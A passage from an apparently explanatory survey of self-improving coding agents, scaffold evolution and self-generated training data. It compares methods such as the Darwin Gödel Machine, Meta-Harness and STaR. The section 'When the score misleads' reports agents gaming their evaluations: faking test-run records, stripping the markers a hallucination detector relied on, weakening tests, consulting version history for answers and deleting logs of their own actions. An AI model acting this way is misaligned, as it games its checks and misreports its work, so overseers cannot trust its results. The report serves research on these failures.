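**Testing in stages.** To save money, only promising agents take the longest test. The child first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the two best agents in the archive then attempts another 140, for a total of 200.

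The system archives each child agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. It discards the rest.

The agents could not change the archive or the rule for choosing parents, so the system could improve its agents but not its own search procedure.

The first agent solved 20.0% of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug reports that human annotators had checked for solvability, and the best agent solved 50.0%. OpenHands, the best open-source agent with officially checked results at the time, solved 51.0% of the same tasks. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 of the SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so most of the money probably went on testing.

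The agents' edits were ordinary software engineering. One added an option to view a chosen range of lines instead of a whole file. A later edit replaced the command that overwrote files with one that swaps one exact passage for another, and makes no change if the passage is missing or appears more than once. Another made the scaffold check the agent's finished work and, if the agent had changed nothing or only test files, restore the original code and try again. A descendant of that version collected up to three acceptable solutions, ran the project's existing tests on each, and chose the best. This built the familiar method of sampling and selecting into the agent, so it applied to every future task.

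A competent programmer could have written all of these changes without knowing how to train a model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also envision agents that rewrite their training scripts and even train a new model, but they left that for later because it requires so much computing power and would add a lot of complexity.

Two comparison runs each removed one part of the design. In the first, the original agent made all the edits, instead of the improved agents. Scores rose early and then levelled off, which suggests that better coding agents also made better edits. In the second, the system had no archive and always built on its latest working version. It made very little progress on SWE-bench, because one bad edit handicapped every later version. In the full system, by contrast, the best agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents.

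To see whether the improvements depended on a particular model, the researchers put other models into the first and best scaffolds.

| Benchmark | Model | First scaffold | Best scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

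The improvements clearly carry over to other models on SWE-bench but nearly vanish on Polyglot, so the results only partly support Zhang, Hu and colleagues' conclusion that they generalize across models. The Polyglot run used o3-mini, and its edits may have fixed problems that the Claude models didn't have. In the second row, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better in the first scaffold than the older model used in the original run. A large part of its gain therefore came from removing obstacles, such as having to rewrite a whole file to change one line.

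### Which agent to build on

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, used a simpler rule: the best agent so far always makes the next edit. To rank the agents, they combined the benchmark score with cost and time:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300 s))

An agent that ran out of time on a problem got half of this value. The starting agent was more elaborate than the Darwin Gödel Machine's. It could hand subtasks to other agents, and a separate model checked every 30 seconds whether the agent was stuck.

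Over 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000, accuracy on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. It reached 47% at the ninth iteration, fell to 27% at the thirteenth, and peaked at the fourteenth. With only 50 tasks, chance alone can easily move a score by 7 points, so the peak probably overstates the improvement a little. The edits resembled those of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The agent replaced overwriting with more precise editing tools, and it built a tool that analyzes the structure of code to find where a program defines a given name.

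The same method achieved little on difficult mathematics and science questions. The agent passed many of them to o3-mini, a model trained for reasoning, which by itself scored 87% and 79% on the two tests. The agent as a whole averaged only 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the extra steps interrupted the model's chain of thought. Better tools had helped the agent navigate and edit large programs, but these questions required little navigation or editing.

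Building on the best scorer assumes that an agent that is good at programming tasks will also have good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that this is often wrong. A high scorer can lead to a dead end, while a mediocre agent may contain a change that makes later improvements easier. They therefore judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The quantity they care about is the score of the best agent that the clade will eventually contain:

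CMP(a) = E[max of U(a′) over all a′ in the clade of a]

CMP stands for clade-metaproductivity, and U(a′) is the performance of agent a′. Nobody knows this value in advance, so the system estimates it by pooling the test results of the whole clade so far:

estimated CMP(a) = tests passed in the clade / tests attempted in the clade

Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 8 of 20, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 13 of 20. A is the better programmer, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favor B as the next parent because B's clade (B and its descendants) has passed 17 of 30 tests (57%), while A's has passed 14 of 30 (47%).

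The system picks agents by Thompson sampling rather than by highest estimate, because a clade with few results might look good or bad by luck. It draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centered near the pass rate of that agent's clade, and picks the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wide when there are few results and narrows as they accumulate, so the system keeps trying uncertain agents until more results come in.

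The Huxley-Gödel Machine also tests agents one task at a time, so it can drop an agent after a few failures. It again uses Thompson sampling, this time on each agent's own results, to choose which agent to test. Stronger members of a clade therefore get more tests, which pulls the pooled average closer to the clade's best score. The system creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents, so 800 tests support about 55 agents.

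Wang, Piękos and colleagues checked how well each method's ranking of agents predicted the best score among each agent's descendants. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with more weight given to agents with more test results, the correlation was 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, 0.44 for the Self-Improving Coding Agent and 0.78 for the clade estimate. Without the weighting, the clade estimate's correlation was only 0.51, not far above the other two methods. They then ran all three methods from the same starting agent, allowing each 800 tests.

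| Method | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench is two tasks out of 60, so the saving in computing time is more convincing. A longer run used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and started from a stronger agent, which improved from 53.2% to 61.4%. On SWE-bench Lite tasks that the search had never used, the same agent improved from 34.8% to 40.1%. The improvement therefore carried over to new tasks, though the gain there was smaller.

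### Who writes the edits and what they read

In the Huxley-Gödel Machine's SWE-bench runs, GPT-5 wrote the edits while the cheaper GPT-5-mini attempted the tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine also relied on a separate model, o1, to diagnose its failures. These systems do not show whether a model can improve its scaffold without help from a stronger one.

Meta-Harness uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, to propose better scaffolds for other, often weaker models. Its main innovation is to let the proposer read the source code, scores and complete traces of every earlier scaffold. The system saves these in ordinary folders, and the proposer searches them with the usual command-line tools. One evaluation can produce 10 million tokens of records, far more than a model can read at once. In the most demanding setting, the proposer opened a median of 82 files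 before each proposal. GEPA, by comparison, works from about 8,000 tokens of feedback at each step.

Lee and colleagues measured the value of this access on the classification tasks.

| What the proposer could read | Median accuracy of its scaffolds | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| The same, with written summaries of the runs | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Earlier code, scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

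Summaries barely helped, presumably because whoever writes a summary has to guess which details will matter later. For instance, a choice about what to store in memory may cause a failure many steps afterwards. In one search, the proposer's first two scaffolds both did worse than the original. Both combined a change to the program with the same change to the prompt, so the proposer identified the prompt as the likely cause and tested the program changes separately. It then tried a safer edit that only added to the existing scaffold, and this produced the best scaffold of the search. Lee and colleagues think coding agents became good enough for this sort of work only around early 2026.

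On TerminalBench-2, an earlier version of the command-line benchmark described above, Meta-Harness produced a scaffold with which Claude Opus 4.6 solved 76.4% of the tasks. With Terminus-KIRA, the better of the two human-designed scaffolds the search started from, it solved 74.7%. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 37.6% with the new scaffold and 33.7% with Terminus-KIRA. The search used the same 89 tasks as the final test, so some of these small gains may not carry over to other work. The evidence from mathematics is better. There, the system designed a way of looking up similar solved problems. This method raised accuracy on 200 new olympiad-level problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which were not used in the search. An ordinary keyword search raised it by 3.4 points.

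In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the same model attempts the tasks and proposes changes to its scaffold, without help from a stronger model. It then works with the new version. The system groups failures that share a cause, such as runs that end without an output file after a long series of unproductive commands. The model reads these groups and suggests several small edits, each aimed at one group.

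The system then tests each edit on two sets of tasks: a held-in set, which supplied the failures, and a held-out set, which the model never sees. If an edit changes the number of solved tasks by Δᵢₙ and Δₒᵤₜ, the system accepts it only if

Δᵢₙ ≥ 0, Δₒᵤₜ ≥ 0, and at least one of them is greater than 0

An edit therefore fails if the agent solves five more tasks in one set but one fewer in the other. If several edits pass, the system merges them. The researchers tried this with three open models, starting from a deliberately minimal scaffold. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved across both sets before and after the edits. AppWorld tests work that involves several apps.

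| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2 → 53.9 | 46.0 → 52.5 | 48.6 → 58.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0 → 36.7 | 19.5 → 41.5 | 22.5 → 52.2 |
| GLM-5 | 46.1 → 57.0 | 52.0 → 55.5 | 44.4 → 85.0 |

Every model improved on every benchmark, in both sets. The improvement on the held-out tasks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the acceptance rule had used those tasks to decide which edits to keep. Terminal-Bench also had only 21 held-out tasks. The minimal starting point left a lot of room for improvement.

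The edits addressed each model's particular weaknesses. MiniMax M2.5 tended to explore for too long, so its new scaffold included instructions to create a first version of the required file early and to change course after 50 tool messages. Qwen3.5 had once written a necessary script, failed to correct it, deleted it and stopped. Its new scaffold responded to tool errors with a reminder to create whatever file was missing. GLM-5 often lost its settings between commands, so its scaffold included an instruction to make them permanent.

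Shah and Kathrotia report experiments in which models from about 32 billion parameters upward wrote updates to prompts and stored skills that were roughly as useful as those from leading models. Reading a batch of failures and spotting a pattern is often easier than solving the tasks. The benefit depended more on the model that used the updates. Very weak models had trouble following them, models of middling ability gained the most, and leading models benefited mainly on long, complex tasks. Shah and Kathrotia nevertheless recommend having a stronger model write the updates when the model using them is small or the edit requires complicated code. In practice, an AI system trying to improve itself this way needs to be competent at programming and debugging, and it needs a set of tasks with reliable scores.

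### When the score misleads

All these loops keep whatever scores well, including edits that exploit a flaw in the test. For example, agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes wrote a convincing record of a test run that never happened. According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the false record then became part of the text the agent was working from, and the agent went on as if its code had passed.

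The researchers tried to use the system to fix this fault. They had the scaffold insert special markers whenever an agent actually used a tool, and wrote a program that searched the model's own text for imitations of those markers. The agents couldn't see this program, and their instructions told them not to change the markers. One agent made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two rounds of edits by removing the markers, which left the program nothing to find. The researchers caught this because the archive preserved every change. When they let agents see the detection code, this kind of cheating became more common.

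Shah and Kathrotia list similar cases from other systems, in which agents looked up the correct fix in a project's version history, weakened the tests they were supposed to pass, or deleted records of their own actions. Written rules against this behavior reduce some of it but don't reliably stop it. It is safer to keep the tests and records where the agent can't change them, and to remove the version history before the agent starts.

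An edit made honestly can also fit its practice tasks too closely. In the Gemini experiment, Shah and Kathrotia let one optimizer rewrite the whole scaffold at once, with no separate validation tasks and no limit on tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash then solved 17 of the 40 held-out bugs, one more than with the carefully tested edits, but used almost ten times as many tokens. When they moved both scaffolds to the stronger Gemini 4 Argon, it solved 12 bugs with the unrestricted scaffold and 15 with the tested one. The unrestricted optimizer had raised the limit on turns from 12 to 28 without shortening old outputs, so text kept accumulating during each task.

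Even if an agent scores higher on new tasks, the same model might have been able to solve them with the old scaffold and more attempts. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) examines this by measuring pass@k with the scaffolds Meta-Harness started from and the ones it produced.

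## Whether a better scaffold extends what the model can do

A new scaffold can raise a model's score by elicitation, where the model succeeds more often on tasks it could already solve, or by expansion, where it solves tasks it couldn't solve before. Single-attempt accuracy doesn't distinguish between them. In the earlier example, a model that could solve each task some of the time scored 20%, the same as a model that had no chance of solving half of them. Evaluators therefore need to run each task many times with both the old and the new scaffold.

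This matters for self-improvement because these systems build on their own successes. An agent that trains on its successful attempts gains little from solving the same problems more often. *Elicitation or Expansion?* points out that even a rare success on a task that used to be out of reach gives the agent something new to learn from. If scaffolds only elicit abilities the model already has, a system that improves itself by rewriting its scaffold will eventually be limited by its weights.

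### Equal budgets

A loop that rewrites a scaffold runs the agent many times, and some of those runs would have succeeded without the rewriting. A fair test therefore gives the same number of runs to a system that keeps its scaffold fixed. Wang, Zhu and colleagues made this comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Every method started from a minimal scaffold with a single command-line tool and got five attempts per task. One method rewrote a shared scaffold for the whole set of tasks after each round, and another rewrote the scaffold separately for each task.

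When the agents had no tests to check their work, rewriting the shared scaffold gave an average of 67.4%, compared with 68.2% for a single attempt with the original scaffold and 72.3% for five independent attempts. GPT-5.4 dropped from 75.3% to 69.7%. Rewriting the scaffold for each task gave 71.8%. With the benchmark's own tests as feedback, the best shared scaffold solved 69.7% of the tasks in one attempt, against 67.6% for the original. Over five attempts, it solved 79.0% at least once, against 82.0% for the original in five independent attempts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent gain came from trying repeatedly.

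A matched budget is a little unfair to scaffold evolution, because extra attempts cost money on every task, whereas a good scaffold, once found, improves all later tasks at no further cost. That advantage exists only if the scaffold helps on tasks outside the search. To check this, the researchers searched on 45 tasks, chose the best scaffold on 10 others, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after. Opus gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed level and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. These results make a large improvement unlikely, but with only 34 tasks, each worth almost 3 points, the test could easily have missed a small one. The search was also short, at five rounds compared with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80.

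### Unfamiliar games

The same researchers found much better results in long games. They used ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The score compares how many actions the agent needs with how many a person needs. This time they started with a strong scaffold, a version of the visual scaffold VISTA with its evolving memory switched off. With 2,000 actions each per game, one agent kept refining its play with this scaffold, while another could rewrite its memory, skills and tools at any point.

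| Average score over 25 games | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scaffold | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Agent can rewrite its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Agent can rewrite its memory, skills and tools | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Rewriting the whole scaffold improved the score by about 80% for both models. The agents wrote small programs for their own use, such as one that showed what had changed between two frames. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to a perfect 100, compared with 1.5 with an evolving memory alone.

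The gains were smaller on five games from EdgeBench, where agents had 12 hours to develop a strategy. Scaffold evolution beat a fixed scaffold by 13.3% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.5% with GPT-5.4, an average of 11%. On the dungeon game NetHack, Claude's score rose from 44.3 to 61.3, while GPT-5.4's fell from 50.4 to 49.0.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation for the contrast. Agents already do well on Terminal-Bench with only a command line, so the remaining failures probably come from the model's reasoning. The games are harder, require adapting to unfamiliar rules, and return detailed feedback after almost every move. That seems right, but each scaffold was also built for one game while the agent was playing it, so its tools and notes record what the agent learned about that game. Being able to build such a scaffold is a useful general skill, but the scaffold itself doesn't necessarily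 make the agent better at the next game.

### Many attempts with the old and new scaffolds

*Elicitation or Expansion?* tests the distinction directly. It used Meta-Harness, with Claude Opus 5 writing the edits, to improve scaffolds for smaller open models. It then ran the old and new scaffolds 64 or 128 times on every test task and measured pass@k. For comparison, it also ran the old scaffold with a larger model from the same family.

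The clearest case is LawBench, where the model has to predict criminal charges.

| LawBench | One attempt | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20-billion-parameter model, old scaffold | 18.9% | 53% |
| Same model, new scaffold | 44.0% | 56% |
| 120-billion-parameter model, old scaffold | 28.0% | 60% |

With the new scaffold, the small model scored 16 points higher on a single attempt than a model six times its size. The lead disappeared at 11 attempts, and by 64 the small model was 4 points behind. Of the 100 test cases, the small model solved 7 only with the new scaffold and 4 only with the old one. Tasks it could solve with both scaffolds account for 21 of the 25 points it gained on a single attempt, so most of the improvement came from eliciting ability the model already had.

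HotpotQA asks questions that require facts from more than one article. With the old scaffold, an 8-billion-parameter model answered 29 of the 41 hard questions (70.7%) at least once in 128 attempts. With the new scaffolds it answered 29 or 30 (70.7% to 73.2%), while a 32-billion-parameter model with the old scaffold answered 32 (78.1%). These differences are small but consistent. One search produced 40 candidate scaffolds, and with every one of them the small model stayed below the larger model on hard questions at any number of attempts. When the researchers reran the search with more hard questions, the small model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, nearly level with the larger model, but the number of questions it answered at least once did not change.

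The results are more encouraging on AppWorld. On its hard tasks, new scaffolds raised coverage over 128 attempts from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%, or four to six more tasks out of 63. The same model with the old scaffold also reached 92.1% when set to reason for longer.

One HotpotQA question shows how a better scaffold can let a model answer a question it previously could not. Answering it required an article about George Litto, who produced the film *Blow Out*. The old scaffold searched twice, but its second query only restated the question. It never found the article in 128 runs, and the model reported that the sources did not mention the producer. The new scaffold based its second query on the name that the first search found. It found the article in 125 of 128 runs, and the model answered correctly in 122.

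This counts as expansion by any practical measure, since the system went from never succeeding to almost always succeeding. Yet the small model must already have been able to write the better query and understand the article, and had only been unable to get the information through the old scaffold. On LawBench, by contrast, the scaffold could only rearrange examples the model already had, and rearranging them could not supply legal knowledge missing from both the examples and the weights.

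### What repeated calls can add

A scaffold can also extend a computation without adding any information. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) proves this for the simple problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. Suppose a model can only determine whether two points are directly linked. A scaffold can query it about one pair after another, keep a list of the points reached so far, and continue from each of them until it finds the destination or runs out of points.

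If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve every case of this problem in a single pass. Letting it write out its reasoning doesn't help if the length of that reasoning grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Asking it again doesn't help either, because separate attempts don't build on each other. The scaffold succeeds because it carries intermediate results from one call to the next.

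The proof applies less strongly to current reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens and keep such a list in their own text. In experiments by Gai and colleagues, either a longer chain of reasoning or a larger model closed the gap on an arithmetic task. On competition mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.6% with a scaffold that called it 85 times per problem. After training on records of those calls, the same model scored only about 36% in a single pass, while a 4-billion-parameter model trained the same way matched the scaffold's score. Some of what a scaffold adds may therefore be hard to move into a model of the same size.

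### Where the improvement comes from

Researchers have also taken evolved scaffolds apart to see what produced the gains. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, compare the old and new scaffolds with two more versions: the old scaffold with as much computation as the new one uses, and the new scaffold with its benchmark-specific shortcuts removed. The total gain then splits into three parts:

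gain = O + T + G

- O, for overfitting, is the score the new scaffold loses when its shortcuts are removed.
- T, for test-time computation, is what the old scaffold gains from the extra computation.
- G is the remainder, which sets an upper limit on real improvement because some shortcuts may have escaped notice.

There were significant gains in 21 combinations of model, benchmark and method. On average, overfitting explained 54% of the gain and extra computation 14%, leaving 32% that neither explained. On LiveMath, a multiple-choice test, 21 of the 35 practice questions included an option stating that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved, and this option was always the right answer. All three methods found this pattern and wrote it into the scaffold.

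The most extreme case comes from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. For a model with 0.8 billion parameters, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a 503-line scaffold that completed every practice task without calling the small model. The scaffold listed where 47 kinds of object are usually found and contained a fixed procedure for each type of chore. Whether this is overfitting depends on the goal. The scaffold would satisfy someone who needed those chores done, and it also worked on new tasks from the same benchmark. But the knowledge came from Opus, so the scaffold's success is not evidence of what the small model can do.

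The remainder was largest on SWE-bench Verified. Even there, two of the four models that had gained from Meta-Harness did worse than before on held-out bugs, even though the method had attributed all of their gain to the remainder. Claude Opus 4.8 gained nothing on that benchmark when it rewrote its own scaffold.

Other studies have found gains that do carry over to new tasks, mostly for mundane reasons. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, evolved scaffolds for bug fixing in eight programming languages with three models, using 20 bugs per language for the search and 50 others for the test. Most combinations of model and language improved. The new scaffolds mainly prevented avoidable mistakes, such as submitting code that did not compile, or editing a test file in a way that broke the hidden tests that decide the score. Code that failed to compile made up 70%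 of the detected mistakes in C++ but under 10% in Go. The scaffolds brought no benefit in Python, where the models rarely made avoidable mistakes. GPT-5-mini gained little in any language, because its failures came from looking for the bug in the wrong place or writing the wrong fix. Among the mistakes they could detect, the researchers found no case in which the scaffold led to a repair that the model could not otherwise have written.

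Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, looked for the part of a prompt that matters most. They divided a 7-billion-parameter model's prompt into four parts: the model's role, its strategy, the format of its actions, and rules for controlling and correcting itself. They then improved one part at a time and tested the result on 134 held-out ALFWorld tasks.

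| Part improved | Runs used for the search | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64.2% |
| Role only | 32 | 67.2% |
| Strategy only | 32 | 64.9% |
| Format only | 32 | 64.9% |
| Control rules only | 32 | 76.1% |
| Control rules only | 64 | 72.4% |
| All four, 16 runs each | 64 | 65.7% |

Only the control rules made a clear difference. These required the agent not to repeat an action that had achieved nothing, to open a closed container before taking something from it, to check that it was holding an object before putting it down, and to stop when it had finished. Improving all four parts together failed because the optimizer needed more than 16 runs to test and accept a single edit. Every part stayed empty, and the final prompt was identical to the original. The difference between 64.2% and 65.7% is therefore due to chance, and it gives an idea of how noisy the other figures are. On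 WebShop, a simulated shopping site, Nguyen and colleagues found no benefit even when they spent the whole budget on control rules. The agent's failures there did not follow a pattern that a general rule could correct.

### One model in every role

Claude Opus wrote the scaffolds in several of these experiments, which makes it hard to say how much a model could improve on its own. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) used a single frozen model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for every role. The model plays a game using a scaffold, rewrites the scaffold after seeing the results, and rewrites its procedure for choosing and testing new scaffolds. Only the code that runs this last step stays fixed. Zhou switched the model's extended reasoning on for the rewriting but off during play, so that longer thinking could not explain the gains.

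The games came from BALROG, a set of text-based games that require planning and exploration. The table gives average progress through each game, in percent.

| Game | Original scaffold | Model rewrites the scaffold | Model also rewrites its search procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 42.0 | 77.3 | 81.3 |
| Crafter | 11.6 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| TextWorld | 40.0 | 46.0 | 65.0 |
| MiniHack | 0.8 | 5.8 | 15.8 |
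| NetHack | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The full system gained between 15 and 39 points on the first four games and essentially nothing on NetHack. Rewriting the search procedure helped most on TextWorld and MiniHack. In Crafter, a survival game, the most useful edits gave the model information that the original scaffold had left out, such as its inventory, the reward it had just received, and which items it could make.

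The scaffolds could also work on new tasks of the same kind. In two groups of puzzles from the game Baba Is AI, progress on held-out puzzles rose from 3% to 98% in one group and from 18% to 100% in the other. In a harder group, which required several steps to make an object, it rose from 0% to 36%. For that group, the model wrote a scaffold that had the model choose the targets and an ordinary search algorithm find the route. This is a small version of the division of labor that Gai and colleagues analyze.

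Zhou identifies two limits. One is the quality of the feedback. The system ranks scaffolds by the formula

r = μ − 0.5 σ/√n

where μ is the average score over n trials and σ is its spread, so that a lucky run counts for less. If every scaffold scores zero, every r is zero, and the system has no way to tell a promising change from a useless one. The other limit is the capability of the frozen model. A scaffold can show the model its inventory, but the model still has to decide what to do with it.

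On NetHack the two limits are hard to separate, because the model's poor play is also why it gets so little feedback. A finer score might have revealed some progress. Claude Opus 4.8's improvement on EdgeBench's version of NetHack suggests this, although the model, scoring and time allowed were all different. Zhou also did not give the original scaffold as many attempts as the search used, or test it with the model reasoning during play. The experiment shows that a model can improve its own scaffold a great deal without outside help, but it doesn't show how much of the gain was expansion.

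### From small models to the strongest ones

The best evidence for elicitation comes from the pass@k experiments, which used open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters, well below the frontier. A stronger model might use a good scaffold better or need it less. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the gain for six models on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Bugs solved with the original scaffold | Gain from evolution, in points |
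|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 |

Three different models took turns writing the updates, and each gain is the best of the three, so the small gains may be partly luck. The weakest model gained little because it often ignored the new material. On a separate benchmark, Qwen3-32B opened a stored skill in only 25% of its runs and followed the skill's advice in 14% of those. For Opus the figures were 96% and 76%. The strong models gained little partly because they had less room to improve, which is the explanation Lin and colleagues give, but their remaining failures are evidently also harder to fix with better instructions. Evolution removed 24% of Qwen3-235B's failures and only 10% of Opus's.

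A new scaffold, like a revised answer, can repair some failures but spoil some successes. The more tasks a model already solves, the fewer failures there are to repair and the more successes there are to spoil, as Xia, Wang and colleagues show in *TransHarness* (2026). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solves 73.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software benchmark, with a simple scaffold. A new scaffold that spoils 1% of those successes must repair 2.7% of the failures to keep the score the same. When Xia and colleagues evolved a scaffold with Meta-Harness on other tasks and moved it to DeepSWE, repairs added 12.7 percentage points to the score and new failures subtracted 16.8, a net loss of about 4 points.

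Their own method compares a successful and a failed run of the same task and turns the difference into a rule that applies only in certain situations. It discards rules that would apply in nearly every run, or more often in successful runs than in failed ones. On DeepSWE it repaired about as much as Meta-Harness but broke much less, for a net gain of 3.2 points. The method improved all twelve combinations tested (three recent models, each with two scaffolds on two benchmarks) by 1.1 to 7.9 points. In the best result, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 89.9% to 95.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. GPT-6 Astra, a much more prominent model, scores 89.9% there with a standard scaffold.

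These are gains on new tasks for models near the top of the benchmark, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues did not find in their experiments. The number of practice tasks may explain some of the difference. Xia and colleagues' method lowered the DeepSWE score by 3.2 points when it had 25 tasks to learn from and by 2.4 points with 50, and it began to help only at 75. Wang, Zhu and colleagues ran their search on 45. A scaffold improved with one model can also help another. *HarnessCompass* reports that a scaffold evolved with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on held-out tasks to 73.6%, from 70.2% with a bare command line.

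None of these experiments with stronger models measures how many tasks the model can solve in 64 or 128 attempts, so a gain of 5 points could still come from eliciting abilities the model already had. The results with small models probably overstate how much scaffold changes would help a frontier model with everyday programming, because its developers have already removed most of the obstacles that an evolved scaffold would remove. But those results may understate how much scaffold changes could help in an unfamiliar setting with good feedback, where Opus 4.8 wrote tools that a small model might not have been able to write.

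Even there, a better model can matter more than a better scaffold. Opus 4.8 averaged 59.3 on the ARC-AGI-3 games with VISTA and its evolving memory. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, VISTA's developers reported a perfect score on all 25 games with Claude Opus 5, although they may have used a different budget. A system that can rewrite only its scaffold has to wait for someone else to supply a better model.

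## Training data a system generates for itself

A system that can train its model can also train it on the model's own successful attempts. Extra attempts at run time cost money on every task, but a model trained on their results keeps the benefit.

### Sample, check, train, repeat

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, turned this idea into a simple loop (the name stands for Self-Taught Reasoner). They started with questions that had known answers but no worked solutions, and repeated four steps:

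1. Show the model about ten worked examples, and have it write out its reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. Discard every attempt that ends in a wrong answer.
3. Fine-tune the original model on the attempts that remain.
4. Use the new model to attempt the questions again, and stop when accuracy no longer rises.

The filter checks only the final answer, on the assumption that reasoning that leads to a right answer is usually better than reasoning that doesn't. Each round of training starts from the original model, which reduces overfitting.

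Related methods share this structure. In rejection sampling, the system makes many attempts at each question and trains on the correct ones. Expert iteration, which inspired STaR, pairs a fast "apprentice" with a slower, stronger "expert". The apprentice learns to imitate the expert, then helps form a better expert. With language models, repeated attempts combined with a checker can serve as the expert.

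The quantity to maximize is the expected number of right answers:

J(θ) = Σᵢ E[1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ)]

Here yᵢ is the correct answer to question xᵢ, ŷᵢ is the model's answer, and the indicator 1(·) equals 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, is

∇J(θ) = Σᵢ E[1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇ log p(r̂ᵢ, ŷᵢ | xᵢ)]

where r̂ᵢ is the reasoning the model wrote. Wrong attempts are multiplied by zero and drop out. Right attempts push the weights toward making the same text more probable, which is roughly what fine-tuning on the filtered attempts does.

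The model in the earlier example has a 40% chance of success per attempt on half of its tasks and no realistic chance on the rest. With four attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, it gets about 800 of 4,000 attempts right. An exact checker keeps only those 800, so the whole training set is correct, compared with a fifth of the model's raw output. The set covers about 435 of the 500 easier tasks, since 1 − 0.6⁴ is 87%. If training on these answers taught the model to solve the easier tasks every time, its overall accuracy would rise from 20% to 50%. The set contains no solutions to the harder tasks, so the model improves on them only if what it learned from the easier ones transfers.

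Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. When shown worked examples, GPT-J initially solved under 1% of two-digit additions and almost none of the longer ones. After 16 rounds of STaR training, it solved 89.5% of additions with up to five digits. A baseline trained on 10,000 sums without worked steps reached 76.3%. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, GPT-J trained with STaR scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

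Part of the improvement came from how the researchers handled problems the model couldn't solve. They showed it the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to that answer, and removed the hint before training. Without such help, the loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems. The hints require known answers. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as its main point of comparison, also reports that this kind of training often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Training only on successes does little to teach a model to express doubt.

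### Reinforcement learning with graded weights

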